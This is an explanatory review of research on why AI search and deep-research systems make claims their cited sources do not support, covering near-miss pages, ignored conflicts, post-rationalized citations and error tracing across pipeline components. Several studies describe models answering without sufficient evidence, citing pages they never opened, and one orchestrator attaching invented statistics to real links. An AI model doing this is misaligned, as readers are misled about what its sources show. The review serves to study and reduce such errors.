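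Some qualifications disappear because the system never reads them. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. To test whether this mattered, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again, varying whether the models received the full text of the cited documents and whether the prompt included an instruction to calibrate claims to the evidence. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored at least 3.

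| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone helped Luna much, but together they more than halved the problem for both models. This suggests that smoothing has two causes, missing text and overconfident writing. It also makes the term "synthesis error" harder to apply. If a qualification appears on a cited page that the model never opened, a reader of that page sees a distortion, even though the model may have repeated its snippet accurately.

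### Conflicts reduced to one answer

Even a simple search, such as one for the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, can return pages with different numbers from different years. An answer that gives one number without a date hides the disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) give this example in *ConflictScore*. They cite earlier research in which searches for 25% of open-domain questions returned contradictory evidence, even when the question was unambiguous. In September 2025 they asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It answered yes, without exceptions, although some of the pages it had retrieved described medical reasons not to.

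Their method splits an answer into claims and compares each claim with each document separately. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. They gave three models contradictory passages on 100 disputed questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The share of claims in conflict was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. A prompt that asked for balance lowered these figures by only one or two percentage points, and a stronger version raised Qwen3-32B's to 56%.

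These figures probably overstate how often answers are one-sided. An answer might give an argument for infinite scrolling in one sentence and one against it in the next. Because the method checks each claim alone, it could count both sentences as conflicts, even though the answer presents both sides. The questions also come from a set chosen for its contradictions, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary searches.

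Two other experiments examine what models do when sources disagree. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models text, numbers and tool outputs that supported incompatible conclusions. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability. Favoring recent evidence would help with the population of a town, but it would do harm if the newest page were a careless copy. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), contradictions between text and structured data reduced the F1 score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 86.0 to 21.9 in one version of the test but only to 76.2 in another, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of conflict.

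Model summaries may also show agreement between sources where none exists. Belem and colleagues prompted five models to include only points that several documents shared. In the news summaries the researchers checked by hand, about 59–67% of all errors were points the documents did not share. A reader would think such a point had two sources when it had one.

Citation checks easily miss this mechanism. If one page gives a battery range of 80 km and another gives 110 km, an answer that states 110 km and cites only the second page is fully supported by its citation. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 198 questions about cryptocurrencies, a field in which figures change within hours and sources often disagree. They list source reconciliation as a separate type of error because an evaluator also has to judge whether the answer relied on the right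 source.

### Gaps filled from memory

A model's memory can interfere by replacing a fact that the sources contain or by supplying one that they lack. Kochelka and colleagues designed their experiment to measure replacement. They took facts from questions about Czech and Slovak topics and made false versions by substituting other names, places or dates of the same type. If models relied more on memory than on the input, they should have reproduced the false facts less faithfully than the true ones.

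The effect was tiny, with false facts scoring 0.049 points lower than true ones on a scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge instead, the difference on the same outputs was 0.177, but its scores matched human ratings less closely. Individual cases were more striking. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year, although its instructions were to preserve all values exactly.

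The choice of little-known local facts may have weakened the effect, because a model can't answer from memory if it hasn't learned the fact. When asked to classify the input as true, false or fictional, the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. But the two largest models were almost equally faithful to facts they had classified as true (4.94) and as false (4.92). This is good evidence that large models rarely contradict short, explicit input. Long web pages about well-known subjects could produce a different result.

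There is stronger evidence that models fill gaps from memory. Zyskind gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions that nobody had studied, along with four related papers, and then replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic. Models working only from the supplied papers should then have stopped suggesting that someone had partly answered the question. The share of answers suggesting this fell by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the missing paper, but by only 14 points when it did. Of the answers that named the missing paper, 81% suggested the question had been partly answered, compared with 17% of the rest.

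Belem and colleagues tested gaps more directly by asking models to summarize subtopics that the documents did not discuss. They instructed the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. This shows that models often fail to report a gap, but not that they filled it from memory, because the summaries may have used unrelated parts of the documents.

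Some of the deep-research reports that Yu and colleagues examined both filled gaps and ignored contradictions. Synthesis hallucination appeared in a quarter of all open-deep-research reports, but in 9 of the 10 that neglected contradictions. With step-deep-research, it appeared in 18 of the 23 reports that neglected contradictions, but it was so common in that system's reports overall that the two problems may have been unrelated.

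A filled gap counts as a synthesis error only if another retrieved page had the right information.

### Citations added afterward

A system can write a sentence first and then look for a page to cite for it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might cite a page that states this, or a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

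A reader cannot tell from a correct citation whether the model used the page. Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the page supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also be to a page that the system retrieved and that causally influenced the statement.

Their experiment used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writes an answer without citations, followed by a version with them. The researchers gave it questions from Google users, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase conveyed no useful information there, so citing that passage for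 it would be unjustified.

Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had chosen the passage at random. It did so in 57% of cases when it had predicted that the passage was relevant but had not previously cited it, and in 55% when it had already cited the passage for something else. A matching phrase in a related passage is therefore often enough for the model to cite that passage.

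Wallat and colleagues found that planted phrases misled one model 57% of the time. Ordinary pages contain no such phrases, so they overstate this result when they describe up to 57% of citations as post-rationalized. They also acknowledge that the planted text could have changed how the model produced its answer, which their test could not detect.

A post-rationalized claim is still supported if the cited page contains the fact. But the match may be superficial, as it often was when Gao and colleagues had a program add citations to answers written from memory.

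### Conclusions that no page states

One report in the study by Singha Roy and colleagues discussed three techniques for reducing the computation that AI models need. Its sources showed that each can help in particular settings. The report concluded that using all three together "ensures" that very large models can run without a corresponding slowdown. But no source had tested the combination, and each technique adds some computation of its own. The researchers call this pattern unsupported composition and found it across systems, but they do not report how often it occurs.

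Combining sources is also the main purpose of a research system, so a conclusion can be supported even if no page states it. In the earlier bicycle example, an answer that cites both pages can state that the price rose by 200 euros, from 2,290 to 2,490, provided that both figures are list prices for the same version. Readers can check the subtraction using the two pages. But the pages do not support the claim that the price rises every year, which would require prices from more years, or that a new motor raised the price, which would require evidence about the cause.

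An inference is therefore legitimate if a reader could draw it from the cited pages together without adding a fact that someone might reasonably dispute. This test works well for sums, dates and simple comparisons, but less well for generalizations, because a sample never strictly proves a conclusion about everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee note that science depends on such conclusions and that the public needs to know what a result means beyond the people studied. The standard they apply to summaries would be too strict for answering a user who asks which of two treatments to prefer.

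For research reports, a better standard is that a conclusion may go beyond any single source but must be no stronger or broader than the evidence. One question in Singha Roy and colleagues' study was how an AI model can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. Sonnet 5 or Luna, working from web search, recommended "soft" protection of important parts of the model instead of freezing them permanently. The cited documents contained evidence that freezing can work, and the judge scored the conclusion 4. The new version, written with the full documents and the instructions, recommended protecting those parts and listed both approaches as options. It still combined several sources but scored 1.

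Singha Roy and colleagues also observed more smoothing when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the question presupposes a winner and the model may drop qualifications to justify one. People given the same instructions disagree about how much smoothing is acceptable. Two annotators gave identical scores to only 58% of the 73 conclusions, although their scores were within one point for 96%.

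## How does a page that almost fits lead to an unsupported claim?

The retrieval error in the bicycle example required two failures. The search missed page A, which had the 2026 price, and the model answered with the 2025 price from page B instead of saying that it had found nothing newer.

Neither failure is enough on its own. If the search misses page A and the model says so, the user gets an incomplete answer but no unsupported claim. If the search finds page A, even a model that is too ready to answer has the right price to work from. The rate of retrieval errors is therefore a product:

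share of questions with a retrieval error = (share for which the search misses the needed page) × (share of those that the model answers anyway)

If the search misses the needed page for 20% of questions and the model answers half of these anyway, 10% of questions end in a retrieval error. How often the model answers anyway depends partly on which pages the search returns instead.

### Why search returns near-miss pages

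Search tools rank pages largely by their similarity to the query, which is not the same as whether they answer it. In one common design, a model converts the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and scores the passage by the inner product of the two:

score = *v*(query) · *v*(passage)

The system computes the score by multiplying each number in one vector by the corresponding number in the other and adding up the results. Texts on similar subjects have similar vectors and therefore high scores. Page B covers the same bicycle and manufacturer as the query and gives a price in euros; only the year differs. It could easily outrank a long catalog that gives the 2026 price in a single line, because the score does not require the year to match.

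Other details can differ in the same way. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, with a near-miss passage that correctly gives the wage a year later. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two women named Mia, a basketball player from New York and a volleyball player from California. A search for Mia's sport will match both.

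Better ranking reduces the number of near-miss pages but can make the remaining ones more misleading. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model one passage that did not contain the answer and told it to decline in such cases. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model would answer anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − *P*(the model declines | question, passage)

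Among passages without the answer, those the search ranked higher were more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues then added a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each passage together and reorders the results. With the reranker, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more distracting. Their explanation is that a passage the search system wrongly ranks as relevant is also likely to mislead the model that writes the answer.

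Vague queries add to the problem. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state, and a page about either matches it well. In agentic search the model writes the queries, so it can introduce the vagueness, for example by leaving "2026" out of a search for the bicycle's price. In the runs that Yu and colleagues examined, ineffective queries were far more common than neglected evidence.

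Search snippets may omit the model year, so an AI model that reads only the snippet can miss the mismatch. Singha Roy and colleagues found that AI models often cite pages they never open.

Sometimes the system cannot open the right page. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about facts from BBC News reports. The BBC restricts automated access to its website. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. These differences may reflect how far each company complies with the restrictions more than how well its search works. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other pages usually had the same facts. But a system that has to rely on other outlets' coverage is more likely to find a page that covers the event but lacks the needed detail.

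The language of a source can have a similar effect. When Suzgun and colleagues asked in Hindi what share of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%. English Wikipedia was the most cited website for Hindi questions, with only 3.1% of citations but still ahead of every Hindi-language news outlet.

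All six chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. English-language sources probably explain only part of this gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transportation and education news, and the chatbots were less accurate on these topics in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favored English-language results.

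### Six chatbots and the day's news

The BBC study ran for 14 days, from February 9 to 22, 2026. It used articles from six BBC services: Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, French for Africa, and English for the US and Canada. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service from that day's articles, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five options and asked for a specific detail, such as a figure, a name or a place. The six chatbots answered with their own web search turned on.

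Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. These are high scores for questions about events reported only hours earlier, and they depended on search. Without search, the chatbots answered 51–61% of the English questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

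Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. The largest was "retrieval failure" (38.8%), in which the chatbot found no sufficiently relevant content. The second was "source divergence" (32.7%), in which it found a page on the right topic with different details. In 9.2%, the answer was malformed, and in 8.2%, the chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning. It misread a correct source in only 3.3%.

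Suzgun and colleagues call the answers based on divergent sources "smart wrong", because they are consistent with what the chatbot read. Some came from a page with the wrong scope, such as one that gave crude oil imports when the question was about total imports. For others, the chatbot did not have the article containing a speaker's exact words, so it reconstructed the statement from general knowledge of the subject.

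Retrieval failure and source divergence together make up 71.5% of the errors. The three judges disagreed completely on 141 answers, so a fixed order of priority determined their categories. Even if all 141 were wrongly placed in these two categories, the correct combined share would still be 62%. The conclusion that most errors involved poor evidence therefore does not depend on the disputed cases, although no human checked the labels.

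The study scored answers against the BBC article and did not check whether the cited pages supported them, so 71.5% is not the share of retrieval errors as *Mind2Web 2* uses the term. If the page GPT-5 cited gives the Indian share of mariners as 10%, the answer is supported, and the problem is that the page conflicts with the BBC article. By contrast, an answer that gives crude oil imports as total imports is unsupported, because the page never stated the total.

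Second, some of the chatbots had found the right information. Claude was asked for the budget per episode of the Canadian television show *Heated Rivalry*, which the BBC reported as less than 5 million Canadian dollars, or 3.6 million US dollars. Claude found the 5 million figure in two sources but chose the option of 3.6 million Canadian dollars, based on a third source that gave "$3.6 million". Suzgun and colleagues present this as a failure of retrieval and grounding, but it is closer to a synthesis error because Claude had retrieved the right figure.

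The multiple-choice format makes it hard to tell how often the chatbots would have declined to answer. The five options in the main test did not include "insufficient information". One question asked how many residents the authorities had to evacuate from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, possibly from an earlier stage of the evacuation, but this was not an option, so it chose 10,000. The correct answer was about 180,000. In an ordinary conversation, GPT-5 could have given the figure it found, with a date.

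The options also made the questions easier. On April 6, 2026, the researchers gave the chatbots the same questions with and without options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without them. Even the accuracy without options doesn't measure how often the chatbots made unsupported claims, because the judges marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, just as they did invented figures.

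A smaller test by Suzgun and colleagues came closer to measuring whether chatbots answer when they should not. Over four days, they used English questions that each contained one false detail, and added a sixth option that let the chatbot reject the question. One article described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe as six friends and three guides. The altered question asked who made up the group of six survivors, and one wrong option repeated the description of the dead.

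A false premise of this kind has the same effect as a missing page, because no accurate page can contain the requested information. The table shows the results for 100 such questions per chatbot. A chatbot "noticed" the false premise if it pointed out or corrected the false detail in its reasoning.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
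| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

These four chatbots had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same service. Claude often recognized the false detail but still chose a wrong option. Real users include false details in their questions less often, and one model wrote all the altered questions, so the figures show a weakness but don't measure how often errors occur in everyday use.

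### How often models answer without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues studied this more directly by separating questions according to whether the retrieved text was enough to answer them. They call the text supplied with a question "sufficient context" if a plausible answer follows from it. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that his mother is Alice and all of Alice's children were born in New York.

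This definition is similar to support, but it applies to a question and a text, before anyone has written an answer. The text must contain enough information to answer the question, but it doesn't have to be true. Even if Page B is accurate, it is insufficient for the question about the 2026 price.

The researchers labeled 115 difficult questions and their contexts by hand and found the context insufficient for 52 of them. Many of these 52 contexts named the person or thing in the question but lacked the answer. The table shows how five models from 2024 responded to the 52 questions.

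| Model | Declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29 | 5 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 5 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 5 | 21 |

When the context was insufficient, the models answered anyway in 27–50% of cases. Even the correct answers are a problem for readers who rely on citations, because the context did not support them. On three larger sets of questions, models were right in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to what the models had learned in training, but some questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, were easy to guess. A test that checks only accuracy counts all of these correct answers as successes.

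Retrieval can also make models less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the retrieved text often contained the answer.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by including questions that nobody can answer. Half of its 1,188 questions had no answer because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information, as the question about the capital of Georgia does. The other half were answerable but similar in wording and length.

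With search, the nine models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of this fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, failed to decline about half of the unanswerable questions whether they searched or not. They did worst when the question left out necessary information, declining only 22% of such questions with search.

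Xie and colleagues suggest why searching does not help models recognize such questions. The web mostly records what people know, and rarely that something is unknown, so a model may take the lack of an answer as a sign that it should search more. They had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Only 13–22% indicated there was none. Six models declined to answer 89–99% of the time when all the documents indicated that there was no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one.

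The contrast may exaggerate the effect of the documents. A question about the winner of a future World Cup is easy to recognize as unanswerable, and a search for it is likely to return pages showing that the tournament has not taken place.

### Which pages mislead models most

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) found that models became less accurate when given passages that were related to the question but did not contain the answer. Random passages did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the benefit of random passages disappeared for several modern models and became much weaker for Llama 3.

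A page seems most likely to mislead a model when it contains something that could pass for the answer, as page B does, rather than just discussing a related topic. Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several kinds of distracting passages. The least distracting were those that only discussed a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question was about Lincoln's own. The most distracting of the generated passages mentioned a wrong answer with a disclaimer. Highly ranked search results were among the most distracting passages overall.

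Amiraz and colleagues also tested whether such passages lower accuracy when the model has the right one as well. Seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered questions from Google users, first with only the right passage and then with a second passage added. A passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and one with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distracting one called it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

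Some of the harm to small models may come from any added text. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models on questions they could already answer from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 51 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary search results, and by 42 points even when the retrieval was ideal. Results for models of this size are therefore a poor guide to how larger ones respond to near-miss pages.

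Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of a near miss most cleanly. They used 959 multiple-choice questions that included "insufficient information" as an option. For each question, they prepared two passages, one with the right answer and one that was true but about another year, place or person of the same name. In October 2026 they reported results for six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only the questions each model had answered correctly without a passage.

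When given only the near-miss passage, the six models switched to its answer 29.3% of the time, kept their original correct answer 56.8% of the time, and declined to answer 12.2% of the time. OLMo-2-13B switched 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. If a search product gave the original correct answer with a link to the near-miss page, the answer would be true but unsupported.

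Namesakes were especially misleading. Their switch rate was 73.6%, compared with 7.6% for questions about another place. The two groups of questions came from different datasets, so how the questions were worded may explain part of the difference.

The models did not always recognize the mismatch, although every passage explicitly stated its year, place or subject. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, they correctly judged in 62.4% of cases that the near-miss passage did not apply. Even when a model had judged this correctly, it chose the passage's answer 20.3% of the time. The same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it appeared with false premises.

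Adding the right passage reduced the switch rate to 0.9%, though passages that made false statements remained much more harmful. The near-miss result fits the two-failure account, because a page about the wrong year does little damage when the page about the right year is also present. Amiraz and colleagues, in apparent contrast, found a clear loss of accuracy even with the right passage present, but their hardest passages included deliberately misleading ones, and their models had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

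Wang and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in models that offered it and did not test the largest commercial models, which may be better at detecting a wrong year. But each of their passages was a single claim that stated its scope. On a real web page, the model year may appear only in a heading far from the price, which makes the mismatch easier to miss.

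## Which step of a research system introduces the error?

A deep-research system passes information through several components, and any of them can introduce an error that leaves a claim unsupported, even when the source page is correct. Suppose a report lists the 2026 bicycle at 2,390 euros and links to page A, which lists it at 2,490. The component that summarized page A may have misread the price, or the orchestrator may have miscopied it from an accurate note. Both errors produce the same sentence in the report, but the developer has to fix a different component for each.

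In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a method for finding which component of a research system introduces an error. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, had already traced unsupported content back through processes with several writing steps. Hirsch and colleagues trace both the content and the citations. They applied their method to the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit.

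All three systems have the usual searcher, researcher and orchestrator. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it. AI-Q's searcher is Tavily, an outside search service. For each query, Tavily returns text from the top three pages and an answer that summarizes all three. The searchers in the other two systems summarize one page at a time.

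### Testing a component against its own inputs

The method checks each component's output only against the input it received. If the searcher gets a price wrong and the researcher copies it with its link, only the searcher has made an error. This also makes judging easier, because the LLM judge compares a sentence with a set of notes instead of hundreds of full web pages.

The judge, GPT-5 mini, tests each sentence *s* in five steps:

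1. It copies out every passage in the component's inputs that supports *s*. If these passages together do not fully support *s*, the verdict is "hallucination".
2. It identifies the citations that belong to each passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support *s*, the verdict is "uncited input reliance".
4. It identifies the citations that belong to *s*. If there are none, the verdict is "uncited output".
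5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with *s*. If these do not support *s*, the verdict is "insufficient citations". Otherwise, *s* passes.

The test ends at the first error. To keep the judge from inventing evidence in step 1, the software checks that the copied passages appear word for word in the inputs, and lets the judge try again if they do not.

The bicycle example can illustrate the four error types. Suppose the orchestrator receives one note that gives the bicycle's 2026 price as 2,490 euros and cites page A, and another that gives its weight as 11 kilograms but cites no source.

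| The orchestrator writes | Link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model costs 2,390 euros | A | Hallucination |
| The bicycle weighs 11 kilograms | A | Uncited input reliance |
| The 2026 model costs 2,490 euros | None | Uncited output |
| The 2026 model costs 2,490 euros | B | Insufficient citations |

A "hallucination" in this sense is a statement that the component's own inputs do not fully support, though the cited page may contain some of it. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety and added two points that were not in its notes. The cited article discusses some of those points, and Hirsch and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had information about the subject.

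In step 5, if a passage in a note cites two pages and the report keeps only one of the links, the judge discards the passage, even if the remaining page would have been enough. The error rates may therefore include some sentences with "insufficient citations" that a reader could confirm.

Extracts that a searcher copies from a page are simpler to test because their source is known. The judge checks whether the full page supports the extract. An extract can fail this check if it leaves out necessary context.

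### How often each component fails

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 English-language tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They sampled up to 10 sentences from each component on each task, or roughly 200 for most components, and left out sentences that needed no citation. The table shows the share of sampled sentences with an error and the model that ran each component.

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
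|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8% (Tavily) | 6.4% (GPT-5 nano) | Not tested |
| Searcher: written summaries | 62.0% (Tavily) | 0.9% (GPT-5 nano) | 14.9% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Researcher | 70.8% (Nemotron Nano 30B) | 46.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 50.0% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Reporter | No such component | 61.6% (GPT-5 mini) | No such component |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% (GPT-5.2) | 16.8% (GPT-5) | 92.5% (gpt-oss-20b) |

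AI-Q's extracts were far more reliable than its written summaries. An extract is copied from a single page, while a summary is newly written and covers several pages, so either difference could explain the gap. MS-Agent's searcher summarizes one page at a time, and only 0.9% of its summaries had an error. This suggests that combining pages is harder than writing itself. The comparison is imperfect because Tavily and GPT-5 nano may not be equally good at summarizing.

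The researcher in AI-Q made more and worse errors than the orchestrator. Hallucinations, meaning content that the inputs did not support, made up 79% of the researcher's errors and appeared in more than half of its sampled sentences. They made up 31% of the orchestrator's errors and appeared in about one in ten of its sentences. Most of the orchestrator's other errors involved citations.

### Tracing errors back from the final report

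Many of these errors never reach a reader, because the orchestrator uses only part of what it receives. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also worked backward from the finished reports. They checked each sentence that needed a citation against the copies of its cited pages saved in the trace, then looked for the origin of every failure.

The method first applies the five-step test to the orchestrator. If the test finds an error, the method attributes the failure to the orchestrator and stops. Otherwise, it tests whichever component wrote the supporting passages, and continues this way until it finds an error or reaches a source page.

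| System | Citation recall | Errors from orchestrator | Errors from reporter | Errors from researcher | Errors from searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | No such component | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | No such component | 0% | 0% |

The three systems failed in different ways. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, and the most common problem was a sentence with no citation. In MS-Agent, only about 11% were hallucinations. Its components refer to one another's notes by internal codes, and some of these codes ended up in the final report in place of web addresses. The evaluation ignores these codes because a reader cannot follow them to a source, which lowers the system's recall even where the underlying note was sound.

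In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. The orchestrator repeatedly attached precise but invented statistics to pages that did not contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on RACE, DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality, so a report can read well even when almost none of its claims are supported.

### Why a fairly accurate component causes most of the errors

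AI-Q's orchestrator made an error in 30.9% of its sentences, less than half the researcher's rate, yet it introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Both can be true because the first figure is a percentage of the orchestrator's sentences and the second is a percentage of the errors in the final reports.

With a recall of 58.7%, about 41 of every 100 sentences that need a citation in AI-Q's reports are unsupported. If the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors, it accounts for about 35 of the 41. Its own error rate would give about 31, which is close, given that the two figures come from different samples and one sentence can have several traced errors. Every sentence in the report passes through the orchestrator, so all the errors it introduces are in the finished text.

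The same calculation works for TrajectoryKit, where both figures are about 93. It does not work for MS-Agent, where tracing attributes about 38 of every 100 unsupported sentences to the orchestrator, but the calculation from the orchestrator's error rate gives only 17. This may be partly because MS-Agent splits the final report between a reporter and an orchestrator.

It is harder to explain why the researcher causes so few of the unsupported sentences. Of the 100 sentences in the AI-Q example, only about 6 are unsupported because of an earlier component, although 70.8% of the researcher's sentences contained an error. The orchestrator may pick the better parts of the notes, or reword a doubtful detail so vaguely that the cited page supports it.

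The order in which the method checks the steps also leads it to attribute more errors to the orchestrator. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the link, the method finds the missing link first and stops. A similar problem arises when the orchestrator relies on an uncited note from the researcher. In one AI-Q report, a sentence about how to inspect a financial model's reasoning came from such a note. The method attributed the error to the orchestrator because the orchestrator should not have used uncited information, but the researcher had left out the citation first.

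The orchestrator was therefore the last component to introduce an error into those 84.7% of sentences, though the notes it received may already have contained errors. The figure is still useful to a developer because it shows how many sentences would stay unsupported, however good the notes became, if the orchestrator didn't change. Hirsch and colleagues used these results to choose two simple repairs for AI-Q, which changed the orchestrator's input or how it was supposed to use that input.

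### How an invented claim reached a report

One of the traced errors began in AI-Q's searcher. A query about the US Space Force returned articles on its new office for coordinating work in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon, and on a test of the Oracle-M satellite. According to Tavily's written answer, the resulting tracking data would go into joint databases and be available to military and civilian users. None of the retrieved pages contained this claim.

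The researcher repeated the claim in its note and attached the links that came with Tavily's answer. The orchestrator then wrote, citing three articles, that public reporting indicated "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases".

The finished sentence is unsupported because the articles do not contain the claim. The orchestrator still passes the five-step test, because the researcher's note supports its sentence and it kept the links. The researcher also passes, because Tavily's answer supports the note. Only the searcher fails the test. The reader sees a cautious sentence with three links to real articles and cannot tell from its wording that a search service made up the claim.

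Hirsch and colleagues present this chain as representative, but few errors passed through so many steps. The searcher introduced one of the roughly 236 errors in the AI-Q reports, or 0.4%.

Errors that began with the researcher were more common, and the orchestrator sometimes made them harder to detect. In a report on cloud computing, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling when Google's Kubernetes service adds servers, including commands that are not in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about "scheduled bounds" and kept the citation. A reader who tried the invented commands would have found that they failed, but the orchestrator's version left them out.

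In another chain, only the link was wrong. The researcher had found figures for how much large pension funds invest in infrastructure, but it cited an OECD report that did not support them. No check of the orchestrator alone would have found this misattribution, because the orchestrator copied both the figures and the link from the researcher.

### The component or the model?

The later components in AI-Q and MS-Agent hallucinate less than the earlier ones, but they also run on stronger models. AI-Q uses Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher and the much larger GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano, then GPT-5 mini, then GPT-5. The lower hallucination rate could come from the component's position, its model, or both.

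Two comparisons suggest that the errors come from the model. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, and most of each component's errors are hallucinations. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit also share a similar task, summarizing single pages. Errors appeared in 0.9% of MS-Agent's summaries, which GPT-5 nano wrote, and in 14.9% of TrajectoryKit's, which gpt-oss-20b wrote. But the systems also differ in their instructions and tools, and Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would run one system with the same model in all roles.

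*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tests the handover alone in a simpler experiment. A model rewrote a short work assignment containing 12 facts and passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, repeating this for six rounds. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in each of five message formats. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, only 61–82% survived. Zeng concludes that large losses require either a weak model or steps that transform the content. Research systems transform content when they select, condense and combine sources, so a strong model's success at passing facts along does not guarantee accurate reports.

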